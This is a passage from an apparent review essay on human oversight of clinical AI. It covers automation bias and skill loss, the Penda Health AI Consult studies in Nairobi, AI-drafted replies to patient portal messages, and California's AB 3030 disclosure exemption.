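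The proposal is well reasoned, but no trial supports it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reviewed 52 clinical studies and found greater benefit when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. This is nearly the opposite of the proposal, because the clinician sees the AI's answer while still forming a view. The review also measured benefit rather than clinicians' ability to catch errors.

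Reviewing every disagreement would take a lot of clinicians' time. In the CORA study, either the physician or CORA was right and the other wrong in 297 of every 1,000 decisions, so a second clinician would have had to review roughly three cases in ten. The reviewer would probably catch many errors, but would never see the cases in which physician and AI gave the same wrong answer. With a better AI and easier cases, there would be fewer cases to review. In an invented example from Amoei and colleagues, only the clinician errs in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%, so a second clinician would review about 14% of cases.

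The same example shows how hard it is to prove that errors are independent. If they were, clinician and model would both be wrong in only 0.71% of cases, less than half the assumed 1.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence, and restricting its use or checking more cases if the audit is too small to tell. They calculate that a clinician and model with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis in 20,000 cases before buying a tool.

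### Training and warning signals

The course did not prevent the loss of accuracy among Qazi and colleagues' participants. It may have made the loss smaller, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A hospital can reasonably train its staff, but it should not count a completed course as evidence that they can catch errors.

A warning attached to a particular case has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial of such a warning with 72 AI-trained physicians. The physicians again diagnosed six vignettes with optional AI recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation.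 The researchers averaged the judgements of three LLMs from different families to produce the rating.

Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signals have the most direct evidence of the remedies considered here, because the researchers assigned them at random and tested them against known errors. The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, but the traffic light seems more likely to have caused the improvement, because a general reminder that the AI is sometimes wrong does not help a physician identify which answer to doubt.

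The traffic light could also cause harm. If all three LLMs share the recommending model's mistake, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong answer, which the CORA results suggest could be worse than no signal. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and other LLMs may spot those more easily than the mistakes LLMs make naturally. The next trial should therefore use natural errors and report what happens when the light is wrong.

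### Loss of skill in the reviewers

All of these remedies work only if the physician could have reached the right answer without the AI. A 2025 study of colonoscopy raised the concern that using AI may erode that ability. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that researchers have documented a loss of proficiency among endoscopists exposed to such tools.

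Colonoscopy depends on sustained visual attention, so the finding may not carry over to diagnosis from a written history. Gitau's worry about pathologists who leave routine slides to software is closer to the colonoscopy case, because pathologists also search images for abnormalities. For clinical reasoning, the evidence of skill loss is still mostly prediction. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a recent review suggesting that reliance on decision support could gradually leave physicians with fewer opportunities to practise. Loss of skill would then be a long-term risk, which a one-hour trial cannot detect.

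A loss of skill among physicians could also be hard to see in a hospital's own figures. Suppose that, after several years, the physicians no longer know the answer in 60 of the CORA study's 1,000 decisions, all from the 643 where they and CORA used to agree on the right answer. Their unaided accuracy falls from 70.8% to 64.8%. CORA can now correct them in those 60 cases, and they adopt its answer in about 39. The apparent benefit of the AI rises from 126 decisions to 165, while about 21 more patients end up with a wrong answer. A manager who compared accuracy with and without the tool might conclude that it was becoming more valuable.

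To detect this, a hospital would have to keep measuring how well its physicians do without AI. It could ask them to record an answer before seeing the AI's, at least on a sample of cases, which would also give them some practice. This would take time, and saving time is one reason hospitals buy AI.

### When human review makes a better system worse

Some critics conclude from this evidence that perhaps physicians should not review the AI's work at all, because they are poor at catching its errors and also reject much of its good advice. In a *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a human review its work to correct errors will probably make the results worse.

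Medical Economics reports that Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. It found that combining humans with AI improved results when humans alone did better than AI alone, but worsened them when the AI did better. Emanuel and colleagues blame the worse results on loss of skill and algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They also point to chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers.

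The CORA study fits their argument, because the physicians who reviewed CORA's answers did worse than CORA alone would have. Out of 1,000 decisions, physicians corrected CORA's wrong answer for 42 patients but replaced a right answer with a wrong one for 91. By these figures, review would be worth keeping only if the errors it prevented were on average more than twice as serious as those it introduced. CORA also ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards, and a stronger one would leave physicians fewer errors to catch.

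*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar result from Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. In a study of 227 radiologists, an AI model beat most of them at reading chest X-rays, yet seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave its findings too little weight. Automation bias and algorithm aversion can therefore both occur, and the same physician may show both on different cases.

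Professional bodies and other physicians have replied to the essay, with varying success. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His question makes a fair point about what patients want but does not answer a claim about accuracy.

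Ranji gives a better reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, arguing that most of the evidence concerns steps in care, such as naming a diagnosis or following a guideline, and that much of it comes from simulated patients. Decades of research on the quality of care have shown that doing better on such steps does not always improve health. Ranji cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI tool improved documentation but not the rate of treatment failure. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is simulated. Two of them have a financial interest in the conclusion, since Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with LLMs in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. They agree that such teams do not always outperform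 the AI alone, but call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

Vignettes also remove one of the physician's main advantages, the ability to gather more information. In these experiments, the physician and the AI read the same text, and everything in it is true. In a clinic, a doctor can notice that the patient looks much sicker than the record suggests, or ask the laboratory whether a potassium sample was spoiled. An AI that outperforms physicians on the same written facts may still benefit from a reviewer who checks beyond them, but a doctor who approves drafts from a screen has little more information than the AI.

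The CORA figures also suggest that the problem lies in how people combine the two opinions. At least one of the two, physician or CORA, was right in 94% of decisions, so a reviewer who always knew which to believe would have beaten them both. No real reviewer could do that, but CORA itself was right in only 87.5% of decisions, so removing the physicians would have discarded knowledge that CORA lacked.

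Rajpurkar proposes a middle course in which AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This would avoid much of the harm from needless overrides and give physicians more time for difficult cases, but no clinician would review the cases in which the AI is confidently wrong. A hospital should therefore use cases with known answers to check how often the AI makes serious errors with high confidence, and repeat the check whenever the model changes. Even then, someone would need the authority to stop the system. The evidence that physicians are poor at correcting individual answers doesn't count against giving someone that authority, because using it depends on noticing a pattern of failures rather than on judging one patient's case better than the AI.

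## Penda Health: an AI that checks clinicians' decisions

Physicians who review an AI's work miss many of its errors, so a clinic might do better to reverse the roles. At Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, the clinician decides what to do and an LLM tool called AI Consult checks the decision during the visit. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask.

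### When the tool runs and when it interrupts

In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of this version rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. But clinicians mostly pressed the button for cases they found difficult, and a clinician who is wrong but confident has no reason to press it.

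Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run by itself. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which Penda introduced in January 2025. It runs whenever the clinician types in and then leaves one of five fields in the electronic record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The system sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with Penda's instructions and a summary of local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

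| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

Even a red alert requires only an acknowledgement, and the clinician can then leave the decision unchanged.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also added the green tick late. Before that, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

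Patients never see any of this. Korom and colleagues wanted to preserve clinicians' autonomy, but there is also a practical reason to show the alerts only to clinicians. Some alerts are wrong, and others point to a gap in the notes rather than in the care. A clinician can check an alert by examining the child again or looking up the dose, but a mother who saw a red flag beside her child's prescription could not tell which kind of alert it was.

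### From note to changed prescription

Korom and colleagues reproduce the record of a 17-month-old's visit for diarrhoea that had started that morning. The clinician noted watery stools with mucus but no blood, fever or dehydration. A stool test found no parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed oral rehydration salts, zinc and five days of metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites.

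AI Consult returned a red alert on the grounds that metronidazole is not indicated for uncomplicated gastroenteritis when no test has found a relevant parasite. It recommended stopping the drug, continuing the salts and zinc, and teaching the mother the signs of dehydration. The clinician deleted the metronidazole. The final note also replaced one sachet of salts a day with 115 millilitres of solution after every loose stool, and recorded advice to keep breastfeeding. It didn't mention teaching the mother the signs of dehydration, which may have been the more important advice for this child.

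This case suited the tool because the record contained all the information the tool needed and the clinician could check the alert against the stool test in seconds.

### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave about half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics, chosen at random, access to AI Consult. For the rest, the tool ran in shadow mode, with its alerts hidden. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups (20,589 and 18,990) add up to 39,579.

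A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
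|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 |

These figures imply that, with the tool, the share of visits in which raters found a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

The raters judged only the clinicians' notes, and they often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing longer notes, a median of 600 characters against 490, and the same care can be rated higher if the clinician describes it better. That may explain part of the large improvement the raters found in history-taking, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall they found in wrong prescriptions.

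Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of prescribing. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because some people go to a clinic for an antibiotic and are satisfied when they get one.

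### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

In the first month, the alerts made little difference. Penda tracked a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part was still red. It began at 35 to 40% in both groups, though only one group could see the alerts. Penda's reviewers found the red alerts generally sound, so they looked for other reasons. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so its responses came too late. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines.

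Penda made the software faster and coached clinicians to write during the visit. It appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% in the first month, which may have been due to chance, but later rose to the 12.7% in the table. The study cannot show how much the technical repairs and the coaching each contributed, because they overlapped.

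Ranking clinicians by this rate has a drawback, because some red alerts should be overridden. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. A clinician who wants a better rank might skip the injection, or reword the note until the alert clears. Penda could avoid this by having someone review a sample of overrides and counting only the unjustified ones.

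Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of visits in which at least one part was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes, the opposite of the loss of skill that some researchers fear. The clinicians may also have been learning what kind of note the software accepts. Penda could test these explanations by hiding the alerts from experienced users for a few weeks and having physicians rate their visits.

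### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a cluster-randomised trial to test whether patients did better when clinicians used the same tool. They published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial randomised patients in groups, each made up of one clinical officer's patients, rather than individually. It ran at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

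The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

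The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission or death would take more than 100,000 patients.

The clinicians' documented work did improve. In 2,000 visits that Kenyan family physicians reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever did not improve. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the LLM cost 4 cents.

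One reason better decisions did not produce a measurable benefit may be that about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway. Sparing a toddler an unnecessary course of metronidazole is good care, but it would rarely prevent a treatment failure within two weeks. Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed only 19.5% of them fully and 57.3% in part. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The comparison group may also have learned from earlier versions of the tool, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

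No serious adverse event appeared to result from the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### What the note leaves out

AI Consult can flag when expected information is missing from the record. Penda's instructions make missing vital signs a red alert, and in another visit a yellow alert included a question about how often a baby was passing loose stools. But the tool cannot detect a fact that nobody asked about or wrote down. If the 17-month-old had stopped passing urine and the clinician had still typed "normal", nothing in the record would have prompted the tool to flag treatment at home. In three of the 12 patient safety reports from the first study, AI Consult could not have helped because the clinician never entered the necessary detail or the patient left too early.

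However, an alert can prompt a clinician to look for something new. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. Njeri listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The murmur was not in any record, so the tool helped only because a clinician listened to his chest.

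AI Consult reads the clinician's decision before checking it, so the decision also influences the check. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, misleading notes harmed GPT-4o more than any other model. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which reviewed the button version, found that clinicians appeared to adopt only about 22% of the tool's helpful recommendations, a much smaller share than of the harmful ones. A later audit of the most serious cases found that in many of them the AI had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. This may explain the difference, because advice to carry on is easier to follow than advice to change course.

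A green tick can give false reassurance. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits whose last treatment check was red and 33.6% of those where it was green. For tests, the colour did not predict errors. Neither study planted errors to find out whether a green tick makes clinicians stop looking for them.

A correct alert can also fail to prevent harm. One infant in the first study had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The infant died. The clinician may not have seen the alerts, which did not appear reliably in the first weeks. The system was not designed to alert a second person when a red alert went unanswered. It would be sensible to send unresolved alerts to a senior clinician for a short list of emergencies, such as low oxygen in an infant.

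### Too many alerts

The tool returned 155,450 responses to clinicians in the first study, or about seven or eight per visit. If every response had interrupted them, clinicians would soon have dismissed the responses unread, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda's main way of guarding against this was to show pop-ups only for red alerts. Its staff also removed requests for tests the clinics did not offer, and fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another.

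Fewer alerts mean some real problems go unmentioned. Early versions gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out, but acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' routines too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Of the clinicians with the tool, 36 answered a survey and 21 did not. All 36 said it improved their care, though some complained of too many prompts and of advice that kept changing. Visits in that study took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, while in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

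### Would it work elsewhere?

There is little evidence from other clinics. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of such tools in use, only five of which reported patient outcomes. In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) describe the effects on decisions and patients as uncertain.

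Penda is an unusually favourable place to test this kind of AI. It has used electronic records since 2017, audits its clinicians regularly, and has laboratories and pharmacies on site. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might benefit more, because they have more errors to prevent. But those clinics may lack the tests, medicines and reliable internet connections that clinicians need to act on an alert.

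The instructions would need rewriting for each new place. The button version once misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. A newer model might avoid both mistakes, but it would not get clinicians to write their notes before the patient leaves. A clinic that bought the software without Penda's coaching could get results like those of Penda's first month.

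## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

Penda's patients never see what AI Consult writes, but in many American hospitals an LLM drafts replies to patients' messages and a clinician decides whether to send them. The clinician reads the draft as a recommendation about what to say, and often about what to do. Once it is sent, the same text becomes an explanation or instruction that seems to the patient to come from the clinician.

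### From inbox to reply

Patients can write to their clinics through portals, secure websites linked to the electronic record. Stanford Health Care handled 246,588 message threads in about three months, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). Epic, a major supplier of electronic records, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023, and many health systems have since adopted such drafts, as the American Society of Nephrology notes in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*.

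When a patient's message arrives, the software gives it to an LLM along with some of the chart, such as the last visit note and earlier messages in the thread. The LLM's draft appears in the clinician's inbox for review before anything is sent to the patient. At the New York health system described in NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the clinician could start from the draft, start from scratch or use the ordinary reply screen.

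*AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025) describes a similar tool at Stanford that drafts a plain-language interpretation of a blood test, scan or biopsy. The physician reviews the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. But US law requires hospitals to release the result itself as soon as it is ready, so a patient may see a number marked "high" hours before the explanation arrives. The physician's review can't prevent a misunderstanding in the meantime.

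### One message, line by line

Suppose a woman who takes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone replacement, writes: "My thyroid test says 6.8 and it's marked high. I'm exhausted and my heart races at night. Should I take an extra tablet?" The test measures TSH, which usually rises when the body has too little thyroid hormone. An LLM might draft this reply:

| Sentence in the draft | What it does | What the reviewer must look up |
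|---|---|---|
| "Your TSH is 6.8, slightly above the usual range." | Explains | The laboratory report and her earlier results |
| "This usually means that your body needs more thyroid hormone, which may be why you are tired." | Explains, but also suggests a diagnosis | Other causes of tiredness, such as anaemia |
| "Your current dose is probably a little low." | Explains, but acts as advice | When the dose last changed, since TSH takes about six weeks to settle, and whether she takes iron or calcium, which can block absorption |
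| "We can increase it to 100 micrograms a day." | Recommends | Her present dose, age, any heart disease and any pregnancy |
| "We will repeat the test in six to eight weeks." | Makes a promise | Whether anyone has ordered the test |

The third sentence turns the explanation into advice, even though it contains no instruction, because the patient has just asked about an extra tablet and could reasonably take "a little low" as a yes. The draft's worst fault is that it doesn't address her racing heart, which more thyroid hormone could make worse. The reviewer can't tell from the chart whether she also has chest pain or breathlessness, so someone has to ask her.

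Real drafts seem to have both tendencies. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' replies with drafts by three small LLMs that a hospital can run on its own computers. Without special instructions or training, the models included a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% of clinicians' replies. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, and the models in 2% of drafts. A software classifier made these counts, so they are approximate, but the gaps are very large.

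Training can change this behaviour. After Seegmiller and colleagues trained the models on examples of better and worse replies, the drafts asked about symptoms 29% of the time and included treatment plans 31% of the time. The researchers also suggest that software could prompt clinicians to cover a theme, such as symptoms, but leave the wording to them. For the thyroid message, a reminder to ask about the racing heart might be more useful than a polished five-sentence reply.

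The reviewer may also need to check who wrote the message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes how Tse and colleagues tested GPT-4 on messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, some written by parents or other proxies. GPT-4 correctly identified the proxy 76% of the time. It disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases, but a reply about contraception, for example, could do serious harm if the wrong person read it.

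### How a draft changes the doctor's answer

An early simulation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston showed that AI drafts can change what doctors say as well as how they say it. For *The effect of using a large language model* (2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues had GPT-4 write situations and questions for 100 fictional cancer patients, which an oncologist corrected for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's draft replies until they were fit to send.

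In 156 ratings of the unedited drafts, the oncologists identified a risk of severe harm 11 times (7.1%) and a risk of death once (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts had errors in assessing or communicating the urgency of the problem, rather than errors of medical fact. The figures don't show how much of the danger the doctors removed by editing.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than to the doctors' own replies. GPT-4's drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' replies, but less often included instructions to come in or the clinic's next steps.

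Agreement between doctors about what to include also rose, from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two doctors who edit the same draft will tend to agree whether or not the draft is right, though a hospital might still welcome the consistency.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox in which four of the AI drafts contained planted errors. Around two-thirds or more of the physicians missed each error, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

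*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a study at an Indian eye hospital, suggests one reason. Nine ophthalmologists answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a GPT-4o draft, or telling the model what to change. They edited only 34 of the 144 drafts they could change directly. They caught some plain mistakes, such as a statement that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye and an instruction to fast for six hours when two would do. But they often left in advice they would not have given. One doctor would tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath, but approved a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong".

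That standard may be sensible for advice about bathing, where surgeons differ, but it is riskier for the thyroid message, because "your dose is probably a little low" is not completely wrong either.

However, answers that began as AI drafts were less often rated harmful. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer had been produced, gave that rating to 14 of the answers written from scratch, 7 of the directly edited ones and 5 of those revised by instruction. Doctors writing unaided gave very short answers and worried about forgetting something. The questions were general and required no chart, which probably favoured the LLM. Even so, a hurried doctor's own reply can also be dangerous, which comparing an AI draft with an ideal reply would not show.

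### Where the saved time comes from

The same study shows why it is hard to save time while checking drafts carefully. Doctors took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer themselves and 28 seconds to handle a draft in the direct-editing condition. But when they edited the draft, they needed 50 seconds, so almost all of the saving came from drafts they left unchanged. They spent a calculated average of about 21 seconds on each of those, which is enough to read roughly 60 words but leaves little time to look up a dose or an earlier result.

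AI-drafted replies have saved little time in practice so far, partly because clinicians ignore most of them. In a five-week Stanford pilot in 2023, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of drafts and spent no less time reading or writing, according to HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024). In the New York study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used 19.4% of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, and replies took 6.76% less time. That saved about 20 seconds per message, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

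However, the New York software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that received no response, which makes four unneeded drafts for every reply. If a clinician spent five seconds glancing at each, the 20-second saving would disappear.

Physicians at a Dutch hospital were keener, choosing the draft as a starting point in 58% of cases, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. Those who kept more than a tenth of the draft's text kept about 86% of it and wrote faster, but physicians spent longer reading before they acted, so the total time was similar. The extra reading is disappointing for efficiency, but some of it may have been the checking that makes using the drafts safe.

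Low use also suggests, reassuringly, that clinicians reject many poor drafts, but it is little evidence of the quality of the drafts they accept. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used an LLM to look for errors in 1,570 Stanford drafts from late 2024 and early 2025, of which clinicians had used 132. The LLM found an average of 0.27 errors in each used draft, compared with 0.69 in each discarded one. Clinicians seemed good at avoiding drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong name or another patient's data.

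Subtler omissions, such as failing to send a patient for more urgent care or leaving out advice about when to seek help, made up a larger share of the errors in the used drafts. Busy reviewers would be expected to produce this pattern, because they notice what is on the screen more easily than what is missing, but the evidence is thin. The differences were about one percentage point or less, and the used drafts contained only 36 errors in total, so one or two messages could account for the differences. The software also checked the drafts rather than the replies that were sent, and clinicians may have added the missing advice before sending them.

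An automatic checker could help reviewers. The Stanford team improved theirs by showing it up to five similar messages that clinicians had already answered. In a test of 100 drafts, a physician found errors in 57 and the improved checker flagged 36. In half the drafts, it matched the physician exactly on which errors were present, or that there were none. It often missed departures from unwritten local procedures. A clinic could use such a checker to highlight suspect drafts, but reviewers would still need to read the unflagged ones.

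Better drafts could also increase automation bias, as accurate software tends to. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while hospital-managed systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the better drafts to need less editing, which would make drafting more useful. Newer models may do better still, but Cao and colleagues report occasional concerns about clinical recommendations and conclude that a human must still review each reply.

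### Explanations of test results

Clinicians have been more enthusiastic about drafted explanations of results. Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of the Stanford tool after several weeks in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*. Of the 244 clinicians who had tried it, 93 replied; 72% of these found it useful for laboratory results and 63% for imaging. Their median estimate of time saved was 1.1 minutes per result. About 42% felt motivated to send comments more often, which could be the largest benefit, since some patients would otherwise receive only the numbers.

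The estimates of time saved come from clinicians' impressions, and those who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond. Most written comments about accuracy were negative. Clinicians complained that drafts skipped or misinterpreted some laboratory values. Reviewers can easily miss a skipped value because a draft that explains eleven of twelve results looks complete unless they compare it with the report. Some clinicians also wanted the tool to draw on recent visit notes. For the woman with the raised TSH, such a note might show that her dose had changed two weeks earlier.

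In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, researchers randomly assigned 61 patients to read either a simple or a complex scan report, along with an AI summary of it, without saying which text came from AI. Patients rated the summaries more readable, easier to understand and more useful than the reports, and the advantage was larger for complex reports. Patients given the simple report trusted the report and the summary about equally. This is good evidence that the summaries were clear, but a patient's trust in a summary doesn't show that it is correct.

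Restricting what the software can write is one way to make these explanations easier to review. The app in *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* only rewords notes that clinicians have already written. It lowered the reading level by nearly three US school grades while preserving the clinical content, but the results were still, on average, above the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends. A reviewer can check a reworded note against the original in one sitting, but would have to search the chart to check a new interpretation.

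In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026) explored another option, using an LLM to suggest questions for patients to ask their clinician, based on their results and records. The woman with the raised TSH might receive "Could my iron tablets have affected this result?" instead of a judgement about her dose. The question can still steer her, but it leads to a conversation with a clinician who can check the answer.

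### California's disclaimer and its exemption

California regulates these messages according to whether a human has reviewed them. Under Assembly Bill 3030, passed in 2024, health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), requires the disclaimer at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills do not need a disclaimer.

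These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. If the clinic sent the thyroid reply automatically, it would need to include the disclaimer and contact instructions, but it could send the same words without mentioning AI if a nurse or physician approved them first.

The April 2024 version of the bill would have required a reviewed written message to say both that AI had generated it and that a human had reviewed it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 3030*, 2024). By August, amendments had replaced this requirement with the exemption, according to the Medical Board of California (2024).

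The committee wanted disclosure so that patients could apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism" to what they read. The exemption fits that purpose if the clinician's review makes the patient's scepticism unnecessary. It also gives clinics a reason to involve a person, which the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counts as one of the law's merits in its *Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities*.

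But the law does not define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum time and does not require the reviewer to open the chart or the clinic to keep evidence of what the reviewer checked. The reviewer need not know the patient or be qualified to change the treatment. A lawyer writing on LexBlog warns clinics not to let review become a formality and reports concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

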